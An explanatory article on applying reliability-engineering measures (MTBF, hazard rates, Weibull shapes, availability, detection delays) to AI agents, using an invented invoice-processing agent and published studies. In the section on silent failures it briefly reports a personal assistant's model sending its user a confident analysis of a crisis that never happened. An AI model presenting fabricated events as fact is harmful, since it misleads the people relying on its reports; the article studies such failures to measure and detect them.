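# Reliability engineering for AI agents: mean time between failures, bathtub curves and reliability growth

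## Basic terms: agents, failures, exposure and failure rates

Reliability engineering is the practice of estimating how long, and under which conditions, a system will keep working, and using those estimates to plan tests and repairs. Its methods and vocabulary go back to the maritime and life insurers of the nineteenth century, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The discipline formed around American military electronics. The Defense Department set up a committee on failing equipment in 1950, and *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* gives the committee's 1957 report a founding role, with the unreliable vacuum tube as the catalyst. Software engineers adopted the methods from the 1970s on, because programs fail at a measurable rate even though they have no parts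 that wear out.

Researchers have recently applied the same methods to AI agents. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that the old principles still provide a usable foundation, but that engineers must reinterpret "stress", "repair" and "exposure" for AI systems. For example, a repair may mean retraining the model or tightening its permissions. They also concede that most recent studies of agents are preprints that use simulated tasks or deliberately introduced faults, and that such studies cannot yet support estimates of failure rates in real use.

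### The agent and its parts

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, together with the software around it, called the harness. The harness consists of prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. On each turn the model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the loop continues until a stopping rule ends it. A configuration is one exact combination of model version, prompts, tools and memory settings. A run is one execution of the agent from a fresh start to its end.

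As an example with invented figures, an agent processes supplier invoices for a mid-sized company. Each weekday at eight, the harness starts the agent with an empty context (the model's input text). The agent opens the next invoice in a mailbox, extracts the supplier, amount and bank account, looks up the purchase order, and then either schedules the payment or passes the invoice to a clerk. Each invoice takes about three minutes and ten tool calls. A full run covers 160 invoices and 1,600 tool calls in eight task-hours, where a task-hour is one hour that the agent spends working. When the agent schedules a wrong payment, the clerk corrects it, ends the run and starts a new one.

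### What a reliability claim needs

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) uses the classic definition of reliability from safety-critical engineering, which is the probability that a system performs its required function, under stated conditions, for a stated period. For the invoice agent, this could be the probability that it works through an eight-hour run on the company's ordinary mail without scheduling a wrong payment. The claim "the agent is 85% reliable" can't be interpreted without the function, conditions and period, since 85% would be poor over one hour but remarkable over a month.

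Pan and colleagues draw the requirements as a "reliability triangle" with a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence at its corners.

Failure is hard to define. Pan and colleagues want the definition to cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong results, so an agent that pays the right amount but skips a required approval has failed. They also count a correct conclusion from invalid reasoning as a failure. This is difficult to apply because, as they note, a model may produce a fluent account of its reasoning after the fact that doesn't reflect how it reached the conclusion. They count it as a success when the system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person. Under that rule alone, an invoice agent that passed all 160 invoices to the clerk would have a perfect record, so the company's definition also needs a limit on handovers, say ten in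 a run.

The operating envelope specifies an agent's users, inputs and tools, and how much drift and hostile input to expect. For an agent that processes invoices, it might include PDF invoices from registered suppliers and the current version of the accounting software, and exclude handwritten bills.

Evidence comes from tests before deployment and monitoring afterward, and it holds only while conditions stay materially the same. When the prompt, the model, a tool or the workflow changes, Pan and colleagues call for recording the change and retesting whatever it affects. One of their examples shows why testing the model alone is not enough. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, yet no single component seems to have failed.

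This requirement is harder to meet for agents than for most machines because teams change agents so often. Suppose the company edits the prompt every two weeks. Each configuration then handles about 1,600 invoices, and if one invoice in 1,000 goes wrong, the company can expect to see only one or two failures per configuration.

### Exposure

Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, and dividing the count by exposure gives the failure rate. Pan and colleagues give an example from self-driving cars on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019, using disengagements (events in which a car leaves autonomous mode) rather than crashes. Waymo recorded 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, but Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per thousand miles compared with Waymo's 0.083. Pan and colleagues know of no field repository that records agents'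 failures together with their exposure.

The unit of exposure for an agent could be steps, tool calls or task-hours, and the choice affects the measured failure rate. If an agent handles twenty invoices an hour and makes one wrong payment per 1,000 invoices, its failure rate is 0.02 per task-hour. If a faster model doubles the pace and makes the same share of mistakes, the rate per task-hour doubles to 0.04 and the clerk finds twice as many errors in a day, but the rate per invoice stays the same.

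An average benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent completes, usually in one attempt at each, and it usually includes no measure of exposure or time period. The National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015), a chapter on US defense testing, uses a similar measure, probability of success, for "one-shot" systems such as missiles, which function once. An invoice agent works all day, so it is more like a tank or an aircraft than a missile.

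The average also doesn't show how success varies across tasks. Khanal and colleagues cite results from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, on which OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt but only 25% in every one of eight attempts. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success and the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 2% (0.61 to the eighth power). So the model must have completed some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. The 61% figure is far too low for a company whose invoices resemble the first group and far too high for one whose invoices resemble the second. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the average also doesn't distinguish a formatting slip from a deleted file.

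### Survival and hazard

Two functions describe when a run first fails. The survival function R(t) is the probability that a run gets past exposure t without failing. It starts at 1 and never increases. The hazard rate h(t) is the probability of a first failure in the next short interval, given none so far, divided by the length of that interval. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which gives the speed at one instant and may change a moment later.

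The hazard rate at a given time is calculated only from runs that have not yet failed. Suppose the company logs 200 runs, 20 fail in the first three hours, and 4 of the remaining 180 fail during the fourth. The hazard rate in the fourth hour is then roughly 4/180, or 0.022 per task-hour.

The step from hazard to survival is short. Let f(t) be the density of first-failure times, which is the speed at which R(t) falls, or −R′(t). Then

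h(t) = f(t) / R(t) = −R′(t) / R(t),

and the right-hand side is minus the slope of the logarithm of R(t). Adding up the hazard from 0 to t, with R(0) = 1, gives

R(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

The hazard rate at every age determines the whole distribution of failure times, as IEEE's *Hazard Function* notes. The integral of the hazard rate up to age t is the cumulative hazard, H(t). When H(t) is small, it nearly equals the probability of failure by age t. For example, a cumulative hazard of 0.16 means about a 15% chance that the run has failed.

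In the simplest case, the constant-hazard model, h(t) is a constant λ. Survival then falls exponentially, R(t) = exp(−λt), and the mean time to the first failure is 1/λ. With λ = 0.02 per task-hour, the invoice agent has a 0.980 probability of completing its first hour without a failure and a 0.852 probability of completing an eight-hour day without one. The mean is 50 task-hours, but if runs could last that long, only 37% would reach 50 hours without a failure.

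Under this model age does not matter, so an agent that has worked seven hours without a mistake has the same 0.980 chance of a clean eighth hour as it had of a clean first hour. The assumption suits failures that come mainly from random outside stresses, according to NASA's *Inherent Availability and Reliability with Constant Failure and Repair Rates*. An occasional garbled PDF from a supplier is such a stress, but a context that fills up with the morning's invoices is not, because it grows with the age of the run.

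The Weibull model lets the hazard rate depend on age through one more number:

R(t) = exp(−(t/α)^γ), with h(t) = (γ/α) × (t/α)^(γ−1).

Here α, the characteristic life, is the age by which 63% of units have failed, and γ is the Weibull shape. A shape below 1 means a falling hazard rate, a shape of 1 gives the constant-hazard model, and a shape above 1 means a rising hazard rate. When a population's hazard rate falls, then stays constant, then rises, its graph is called the "bathtub curve". NIST's *Repairable systems, non-repairable populations and lifetime distribution models*, a page of the same handbook, gives the example of a car's fuel pump with shape 1.5 and a characteristic life of 8,000 hours. A pump that runs 800 hours a year reaches 4,000 hours in five years, so about 30% of the pumps fail in that time (1 − exp(−0.5^1.5) = 0.298).

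The table compares three shapes for the invoice agent, with α chosen so that the chance of a day without failures is the same for all three.

| Shape γ | α (task-hours) | Hazard rate at 1 hour | Hazard rate at 8 hours | R(1) | R(4) | R(8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 312.5 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.945 | 0.893 | 0.852 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 0.923 | 0.852 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.852 |

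A company that records only whether each day was free of failures cannot tell these agents apart, but they need different treatment. Suppose the harness restarts the agent at noon and the restart returns it to age zero. With shape 2, the chance of a failure-free day rises from 0.852 to 0.961 × 0.961, or 0.92. With shape 0.5, it drops to 0.80 because the agent goes through its failure-prone first hour twice. With shape 1, the restart does not change the chance.

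### Failing once and failing repeatedly

People throw away a light bulb when it fails, but they repair a server, which can then fail again. NIST uses the term "hazard rate" only for first failures in a population of items that are not repaired. For a repaired system, N(t) is the number of failures up to time t, and M(t) is the expected value of N(t). The slope of M(t) is the failure intensity, the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, which NIST calls the rate of occurrence of failures. Unlike the hazard rate, the failure intensity is not conditional on the system having survived so far.

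Within a single run, an agent resembles a non-repairable item such as a light bulb, and the relevant measure is the time to first failure. For an agent that makes payments, this is the time from its fresh start each morning to the first wrong payment. Over a deployment, the agent resembles a repairable system such as a server, because a clerk corrects each error and the agent carries on. The relevant measure is then failure intensity, the number of failures per task-hour, with age counted from launch. An agent's hazard rate may rise through each day while its failure intensity falls from month to month because the team keeps improving the prompts.

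The basic model for the repaired case is the Poisson process with constant intensity λ. The number of failures in total exposure T then has mean λT, and the probability of exactly k failures is

P(N(T) = k) = exp(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

A month of twenty working days gives the invoice agent 160 task-hours. At 0.02 failures per task-hour, the expected number of failures is 3.2. The probability of no failures in a month is about 4%, and the probability of six or more is about 10%. A manager who sees two failures in May and six in June therefore has little reason yet to think anything has changed.

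According to the National Research Council, such calculations in US defense testing usually assume that a repair leaves the system "as good as new", that every test article follows the same failure distribution, and that this distribution is exponential. For a machine with many parts, the Council finds it more plausible in many instances that replacing one part leaves the system about "as bad as old". A restarted agent is a mixture of the two. Restarting clears its context, but any memory files, existing ledger entries and flaws in the prompt remain. If the agent misreads credit notes as invoices, it will misread the next one after a restart too, and its failure intensity depends on how often credit notes arrive.

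Failures with a common cause like this tend to cluster, which a Poisson process does not allow for. Pan and colleagues tested for this in their self-driving data by dividing the observed scatter of the monthly counts by the scatter that a Poisson model predicts. The ratio should be near 1 if the model fits. It was 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI.

When the failure intensity is constant, its inverse is the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is estimated as total exposure divided by the number of failures. The Council warns that no system has a single true MTBF, because it varies with the conditions and the pattern of use. The invoice agent's MTBF would probably be shorter at the end of the financial year, when suppliers send corrections and credit notes in bulk, than in an ordinary week.

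## Estimating the mean time between failures of an agent

To estimate an agent's MTBF, a team fixes the configuration, defines what counts as a failure, chooses a unit of exposure, logs exposure and failures, and divides total exposure by the number of failures. Most mistakes happen before the division, when the team decides what to count as exposure and failures.

### From a log to an estimate

The company that runs the invoice agent freezes the model version, prompts, tools and memory settings. It defines a failure as a scheduled payment with the wrong amount, supplier or bank account, and it measures exposure in task-hours. It logs each failure under the time when the agent scheduled the payment. It also records when someone noticed the failure, because it will need the gap between the two times to judge how many failures it hasn't found yet.

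The estimate depends on the definition of failure as much as on the agent. Khanal and colleagues adapt MTBF by replacing running time with task duration, and they count degraded results as failures, as well as tasks the agent doesn't complete. If the company did the same, a correct payment booked to the wrong cost centre would count as a failure, and the MTBF would fall even though the agent hadn't changed.

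After ten working weeks the log shows 400 task-hours and 8 wrong payments. The estimated MTBF is 400/8 = 50 task-hours.

Eight is a small count, and another ten weeks with the same agent could easily bring five wrong payments or twelve. Under the constant-hazard model the count follows a Poisson distribution, which gives exact 95% limits for the MTBF. For r failures in an exposure T that the team fixed in advance, they are

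lower limit = 2T / χ²(0.975; 2r + 2)

upper limit = 2T / χ²(0.025; 2r),

where χ²(p; k) is the value that a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom stays below with probability p. Spreadsheets have this function built in. For the invoice agent the limits are 800/31.53 = 25 hours and 800/6.91 = 116 hours.

The limits have a plain meaning. If the true MTBF were 25 hours, the company should have expected about 16 wrong payments in 400 hours, and it would have seen 8 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If the true MTBF were 116 hours, it should have expected between 3 and 4, and it would have seen 8 or more only 2.5% of the time. (If the company had decided to stop at the eighth failure, whenever that came, the lower limit would use 2r degrees of freedom instead of 2r + 2.)

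More data narrows the interval slowly. With 32 failures in 1,600 task-hours, the estimate is still 50 hours and the interval runs from about 35 to 73. An agent that runs eight hours each weekday takes 40 weeks to reach 1,600 task-hours, so a company that edits the prompt every two weeks never collects that much data on one configuration.

The manager probably wants to know the chance of getting through an eight-hour day without a wrong payment. With an MTBF of 50 hours, it is exp(−8/50), or 85%. Applying the same formula to the ends of the MTBF interval gives a range from 73% to 93%. In a month of twenty working days, about three would have at least one wrong payment, though the data are also consistent with one or five.

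If an agent has an MTBF of 50 hours and a constant hazard, only 37% of its runs would last 50 hours. Half would fail by 35 hours, and a few very long runs pull the mean up to 50. People often mistake the MTBF for a typical life. The company has to test separately whether the hazard is constant.

It is also easy to forget that the 50 hours are for one copy of the agent. Ten copies working at the same time produce a wrong payment about every five hours.

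Equipment makers sometimes publish an MTBF that they predicted from failure data on the parts. A paper on Reliabilityweb, a trade site for maintenance engineers, discusses how these predictions differ from the MTBF that operators observe. There is no comparable failure data for the parts of an agent, so anyone who quotes an agent's MTBF should be able to produce the log it was calculated from.

### Repair time and availability

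*Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, reserves mean time to failure (MTTF) for things that nobody repairs and MTBF for things that go back into service. The invoice agent has an MTTF within a run and an MTBF over the whole deployment. The two are equal if the hazard is constant. If the agent gets worse as its context fills up, they can differ, because daily restarts end each run before the agent reaches its worst stage.

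Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until the system works properly again. Availability is the share of time in which the system works:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR).

The formula follows from each cycle consisting of one stretch of work and one repair. It holds only if the MTBF excludes repair time, as it does when exposure is measured in task-hours of proper work. If the clerk needs two hours to reverse a payment and restart the agent, availability is 50/52, or 96%. Over the 95% interval for the MTBF, availability ranges from 93% to 98%.

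It is clear when repair time begins for a crashed server, but less clear for an agent that schedules a wrong payment and carries on with the next invoice. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) splits each recovery into the time taken to detect the fault, choose a response and carry it out. Suppose the clerk notices the wrong payment after 24 task-hours and needs two more to correct it. If the company counts all 26 hours as downtime, availability drops to 50/76, or 66%.

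How much time to count as downtime depends on the fault. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) counts any period in which a system produces incorrect or unreliable outputs. That seems right if the agent has stored a wrong bank account and will keep using it. It seems too harsh for one misread digit if the agent handled the next 480 or so invoices correctly.

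Or's formula measures recovery time from the moment the fault is detected, so it omits the detection delay, even though the paper's breakdown lists that delay as a component. A team that copies the formula should start timing at the error. The same paper proposes a simpler index, 1 − MTTR/MTBF, and proves that it never exceeds long-run availability. With x = MTTR/MTBF, the index is 1 − x and availability is 1/(1 + x), and the index can't be larger because (1 − x)(1 + x) = 1 − x² is never more than 1. For a two-hour repair, the index is 0.960 and availability is 0.962. For a 26-hour repair they are 0.48 and 0.66, and the index turns negative once repairs take longer than the MTBF.

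### An MTBF from a public status page

Mishra and colleagues propose applying MTBF and related measures to AI systems in general. They call AI systems "better than new" repairable systems, because each new version should outperform the one it replaces, and they suggest using MTBF to plan version updates and maintenance. They also define a mean time to data drift, which is the average time until the inputs differ significantly from the model's training data. The "better than new" idea conflicts somewhat with using MTBF. If every repair improves the system, an average over many versions doesn't describe any of them, so the useful quantity is the trend in time between failures.

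To demonstrate the framework, they used the incidents OpenAI listed on its public status page between 1 May and 21 October 2024. They sorted 91 incidents into subsystems and put 42 of them, including 17 for ChatGPT, under code and software. They give an MTBF of 10 days for those ChatGPT incidents, 22 days for authentication, which had 8 incidents, and 173 days for components with a single incident.

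Each of these figures is the length of the window, 173 days, divided by the number of incidents. They measure exposure in calendar days, so a day with twice the traffic counts the same as any other. The failure rate given for ChatGPT, 9.8 "per day", can't be right, since it would mean a failure every two and a half hours. Seventeen incidents in 173 days is 0.098 per day, so the printed figure fits a rate per hundred days.

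The ten-day MTBF also leaves out ChatGPT incidents that the team assigned to other categories, nine to computing and one to data. Which subsystem failed makes no difference to a user who can't reach ChatGPT, so the MTBF from the user's point of view should count all 27 incidents, which lowers it to 6.4 days.

The paper gives no confidence intervals, but they can be calculated from the incident counts. Seventeen incidents in 173 days are consistent with an MTBF of about 6 to 17 days. One incident in 173 days is consistent with an MTBF of a month to almost 19 years, so the 173-day entries are almost uninformative. Availability can't be estimated either, because the table rounds ChatGPT's repair time to 0 days.

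Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is subjective and that they had little data. The larger problem is that no status page lists each wrong answer, although the paper counts any deviation from expected performance as a failure. Many of the ChatGPT incidents were spikes in demand, and others were things like a browser that didn't work or too many captcha requests, which are failures of a service to respond. The numbers could still help someone who runs an agent on a hosted model estimate how often the model will be unreachable, but not how often the agent will do the wrong thing.

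### Failures that nobody notices

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, divides failures into loud and silent. A loud failure produces a signal that ordinary monitoring detects, such as a crash or a server error. In a silent failure, the system reports success and passes every health check, but the work is wrong. *FailureAtlas* argues that few silent failures appear in reliability statistics because people lack the means to notice them, not because they are rare.

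There is some evidence that agents' failures can go undetected. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 execution traces from seven agent frameworks on two security-focused datasets, or about one for every six traces. The tasks were chosen for their bearing on security, so that share shouldn't be applied to ordinary office work. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey in which no standard metric detected more than two of seven ways that agents fail in production. In one of Pandey's cases, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

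Benchmark traces can't show how long a silent failure lasts in real use. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied this over eight weeks in a single system, a personal assistant that runs on one Mac and talks to its user over WhatsApp and Discord. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarizing notes and writing an evening digest, and calls models from eight providers. By the end of the study, Wu, who owns and operates the assistant, had protected it with 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks.

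Wu collected all 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, continued for some time while all automated indicators stayed green, and ended with a full written analysis of their causes. Within them, Wu counted at least 28 cases in which an error signal existed in the system but never reached a person in usable form. The table gives Wu's five classes, with one example of each.

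| Class of silent failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the operating environment | 1, plus 6 lesser events | A text tool choked on an invalid character and stopped the monitoring script for 7 days |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A component looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without its filter for 5 days |
| Error swallowed or stripped of its cause | 5 | An evening digest failed two days running, and the alert gave no hint of the reason |
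| Fabrication by the model | 4 | The assistant sent its user an analysis of a "platform crisis" that never happened |
| Skipped operational step or blocked diagnostic tool | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days |

The fabricated crisis started with one malformed character in some scraped text. It made a request fail, and a logging mistake put the resulting error messages in the store meant to supply the model with notes. The model then wrote a confident report about trouble at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Every component ran as coded, and the system delivered the report as a routine digest.

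Wu reports that silent failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, although the paper also describes a nine-hour outage during which three separate alarms failed. A person reading the assistant's output caught roughly 70% of the failures. Unit tests caught almost none, partly because an error that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. Wu estimates that detecting a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it. An agent with an MTBF of 50 hours and a one-hour repair time would be available 98% of the time if failures were detected immediately. A detection delay of 10 hours would lower its availability to 82%, and a delay of 100 hours would lower it to 33%.

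The study covers one system with one unusually attentive user, and Wu doesn't expect the frequencies to carry over to others. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, the AI assistant that also helped build the system and drafted the paper, and no independent person checked the classification. The collection contains only failures that someone eventually noticed, so those that went undetected longest may be missing. The 22 incidents in 55 days average one every two and a half days, but this isn't an MTBF, because Wu reports no running hours and left out crashes that were immediately obvious. The long detection delays are the more believable finding, because including the missing failures would make the delays longer.

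Late discovery makes an agent's MTBF look better than it is. Suppose that wrong payments come to light when suppliers complain, after an exponentially distributed delay that averages 160 task-hours, or four working weeks. If the agent makes mistakes evenly over an exposure T and the mean delay is m, the share that has surfaced by the end of the count is

1 − (m/T) × (1 − exp(−T/m)).

With m = 160 and T = 400, this is 0.63. The 8 known failures then suggest a total of between 12 and 13, and an MTBF of about 32 hours instead of 50. If the company waits another twelve weeks before making its final estimate for those 400 hours, less than 2% of the failures should still be undiscovered.

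Waiting doesn't help with mistakes that no supplier reports, such as overpayments. The company could estimate how many of these there are by planting some. It could add 20 wrong payments to the queue, block them from going out, and count how many its routine checks find. If they find 16, the detection rate is about 80%, so the 8 recorded failures suggest about 10 real ones and an MTBF of about 40 hours. Wu uses a similar method called "sabotage validation", which means breaking something on purpose to see whether the check meant to catch it goes off. It found 67 checks that had been running empty code for months and passing every time.

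Even this is probably optimistic, because people plant the kinds of error they can think of. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the automated checks had missed 12 because nobody had imagined those kinds of failure.

### Restarts, updates and uneven hours

The interval from 25 to 116 hours assumes that the eight failures were separate events. They may not have been, because some causes, such as a file left on disk, persist through restarts and can produce repeated failures. In one of Wu's incidents, the assistant wrote "task complete" notes into a file whose name the surrounding software reserved as a control signal. From then on, the software prompted the model to reply with only an acknowledgement and removed that acknowledgement before sending, so the user got no replies for 13 hours.

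Suppose the invoice agent saved a wrong bank account for one supplier, and five of the eight wrong payments went to that account before the clerk found the entry. The eight failures then have only four causes. The estimate of 50 hours between wrong payments is still correct as an average over those ten weeks, but the interval around it is too narrow because it was calculated as if the eight failures were independent. Counting causes gives an MTBF of 100 hours, with an interval from 39 to 367 hours. Both numbers are worth logging, since the clerk's workload depends on the number of wrong payments and the engineers' workload depends on the number of causes.

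Updates cause a different problem because they can change the failure rate. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each update as a repair with its own version number and comparing failures before and after. Suppose the company changed the prompt halfway through, with 6 failures in the 200 hours before and 2 in the 200 hours after. The pooled estimate of 50 hours describes neither prompt. The estimate for the new prompt alone is 100 hours, but with only two failures, the interval runs from 28 to more than 800 hours. If the change had done nothing, a split at least as lopsided as six to two would still occur 29% of the time.

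The company must therefore choose between an average that mixes two agents and an estimate based on very little data. A reasonable compromise is to report the new configuration's figure with its interval, and to pool it with older data only when the change shouldn't affect payments, such as new wording in the messages to clerks. Whoever makes that judgement should write it down before looking at the counts.

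Wu's assistant switches automatically to another provider's model when its usual one is unavailable, so its configuration can change from one call to the next. The log should record the model that actually answered, because recording only the intended model would attribute the substitute's failures to the wrong agent.

Some task-hours are also harder than others. Suppose the company spent 80 of its 400 task-hours on month-end corrections, and 6 of the 8 failures happened then. The MTBF is about 13 hours at month-end and 160 hours otherwise. The chance of an eight-hour day without a failure is 55% at month-end and 95% on other days, so the overall figure of 85% is too high for month-end and too low for the rest of the month.

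The remedy is to weight the separate rates by the operational profile, which is how often the agent meets each kind of task and condition in real use. If the company hands routine invoices to another system and the agent's work becomes half month-end corrections, its expected failure rate is 0.5 × 6/80 + 0.5 × 2/320 = 0.041 per task-hour. The MTBF would then be about 25 hours, half the original figure, even though the agent hasn't changed. An MTBF from someone else's deployment needs the same correction, but the publisher usually doesn't give the mix of work needed to make it.

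### Agents that repair themselves

When a tool call times out, an agent's harness can repeat it, and when a request returns an error message, the model can read it and correct the request. tianpan.co's blog post *MTBF Is Dead When Your Agent Self-Heals* argues that this makes MTBF meaningless, because MTBF needs separate failures with time between them, and an agent recovers from its failures inside a run that ends in success. The post describes an unnamed team whose dashboards showed 98% of requests succeeding while its bill for tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) was four times the forecast. When the team counted retries, it found that the median successful request made 2.7 tool calls, compared with the 1.0 in its design. The anecdote is plausible, but a median of whole numbers can't be 2.7, so the figure is probably a mean.

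The post also claims that MTBF requires failures to be independent, and objects that a model that misunderstands what a tool expects will make the same mistake on every retry.

Dividing exposure by failures gives a valid long-run average whether or not the failures are independent, but dependence makes the chi-square interval and the formula for the probability of a shift without failures unreliable. A team can reduce this problem by counting a burst of identical retries as one failure.

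Logging two kinds of event addresses the complaint about hidden failures. A fault is anything that goes wrong inside a run, whether or not the agent recovers, and a failure is a fault that ends in a wrong payment. If the log records the time of each fault and each recovery, the MTBF can be measured from one recovery to the next fault. Suppose that the invoice agent's 400 task-hours contain 1,200 faults from which it recovered, such as timeouts and misread PDFs that it read correctly on another try. Its MTBF is then about 20 minutes for faults and 50 hours for wrong payments.

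Separate counts also help with the shortage of data. The agent recovers from about 24 faults a day, so if a provider's update doubled that number, the company would see it by the next evening. A doubling in wrong payments, from 8 to 16 in ten weeks, could take most of those ten weeks to notice. The blog post similarly recommends tracking how many recoveries each run needs and what they cost. It predicts that recoveries will rise before the success rate falls. That is a reasonable guess, but the post offers no data for it, and it holds only if the share of faults that slip through, here roughly one in 150, stays about the same. A new model that made fewer mistakes but caught a smaller share of them could lower the fault count and still pay more suppliers wrongly.

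It isn't clear how well any of this works outside a test. When Or tried the measures on 200 simulated runs, the experiment itself introduced the reasoning errors, so the time of each fault was known. In the company's office, nobody records when the agent gets the wrong idea about a supplier. The harness can log timeouts, rejected calls and retries automatically, and the fault rate from those should be trustworthy. But a wrong payment that looked right causes no retry, so someone has to read the output to find it.

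## Checking whether the failure rate stays constant during a run

The invoice agent's MTBF of 50 task-hours implies an 85% chance of an eight-hour day without a wrong payment. If the company counted failures over full eight-hour runs, that forecast is about right even if the hazard rises or falls during the day, because the average covers every hour of it. The forecast becomes unreliable when the company applies the same MTBF to a run of another length. For a sixteen-hour run without a restart, a constant hazard gives a 73% chance of no wrong payment (0.852 squared), a hazard that rises with Weibull shape 2 gives 53%, and one that falls with shape 0.5 gives 80%.

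Researchers disagree about which of these describes agents. Much of the disagreement concerns one set of data, in which time doesn't mean running time.

### The half-life argument

METR, a research non-profit, tests AI models on software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve of success rate against the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

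Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple reason why success falls with length: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The success rate then halves at regular intervals, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample does, and the 50% horizon T₅₀ is the agent's half-life:

R(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀).

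Setting R(t) equal to a required success rate p and solving for t gives the horizon at that rate:

T_p = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5.

For p = 0.8 the ratio is 0.223/0.693, or 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be a little under a third of the 50% horizon. As a rough check, an agent with an 80% chance of getting through each of three equal stretches has a 0.8³ = 0.51 chance of getting through all three. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The horizon shortens quickly as the required success rate rises, so an agent with a half-life of one hour could handle tasks of about nine minutes at 90% and 52 seconds at 99%.

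If the failure rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This is why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't simply do a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord suggested that a long task is a chain of subtasks, all of which must succeed. The subtasks can be unequal, as long as the chance of success depends only on the task's total duration, however it is divided. If this is right, agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes, because otherwise a failed subtask wouldn't end the attempt.

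Ord drew exponential curves over METR's chart and judged by eye that they fitted about as well as METR's log-logistic curves (S-shaped on a logarithmic time axis), with one parameter instead of two. He called the result merely suggestive and asked for a formal test. Human performance didn't fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but the actual rate was above 20%.

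The "minutes" in this model are minutes of human work. METR gives each run a pass or a fail at the end, and its analysis ignores how long the AI took, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out. Nobody recorded when a run went wrong. The hazard in the half-life model therefore comes from comparing short tasks with different, longer tasks, not from watching agents work. If a clerk needs ten minutes for an invoice that the agent handles in three, the agent's eight-hour day counts as about 27 hours on METR's scale. Even a perfect estimate of the agent's time horizon wouldn't show whether it makes more mistakes at four in the afternoon than at nine in the morning.

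### The reversal of February 2026

Ord withdrew the half-life hypothesis nine months later. In January 2026, Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and estimated a shape parameter below 1 for every model, which implies a falling hazard. Ord accepted the finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, posted on 4 February, because it was statistically significant for each model separately. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a Weibull curve has an extra parameter and so always fits at least as well as an exponential one. The shape parameters clustered around 0.6 for agents, compared with about 0.37 for people, and hardly changed as models improved.

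The change matters most for high success rates. With Weibull shape γ, the earlier formula becomes

T_p = T₅₀ × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/γ).

If an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours, its 99% horizon is 4.3 minutes under a constant hazard, but about 16 seconds under a Weibull hazard with a shape parameter of 0.6. With that shape, the agent also succeeds more often on tasks longer than five hours than the constant-hazard model predicts.

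METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the two differ greatly at the extremes. The Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he thought it more plausible a priori, but he called the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

### Mixed tasks can look like a falling hazard

Mixing easy and hard tasks is a more basic problem than the choice of curve, because the pooled hazard can fall even when the hazard for each kind of task is constant. Suppose an agent gets equal numbers of easy tasks, with a constant hazard of 0.05 per hour, and hard tasks, with a constant hazard of 0.5 per hour. Most of the hard tasks fail early, so easy tasks make up a growing share of the runs still going, and the pooled hazard falls.

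| Hours | Share of runs still without a failure | Hard tasks among them | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.275 |
| 1 | 78% | 39% | 0.225 |
| 2 | 64% | 29% | 0.180 |
| 5 | 43% | 10% | 0.093 |
| 10 | 31% | 1% | 0.055 |

A Weibull curve drawn through the success rates at one hour and five hours has a shape parameter of 0.76, so an analyst who saw only the pooled curve would conclude that the agent gets more dependable as it works.

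This effect is well known in demography, where a group's death rate can fall while every member's own risk stays level or rises, because frail people die earlier. Ord had raised the possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, noting that some tasks may be harder per minute than others and that averaging over them would produce a curve with a declining hazard.

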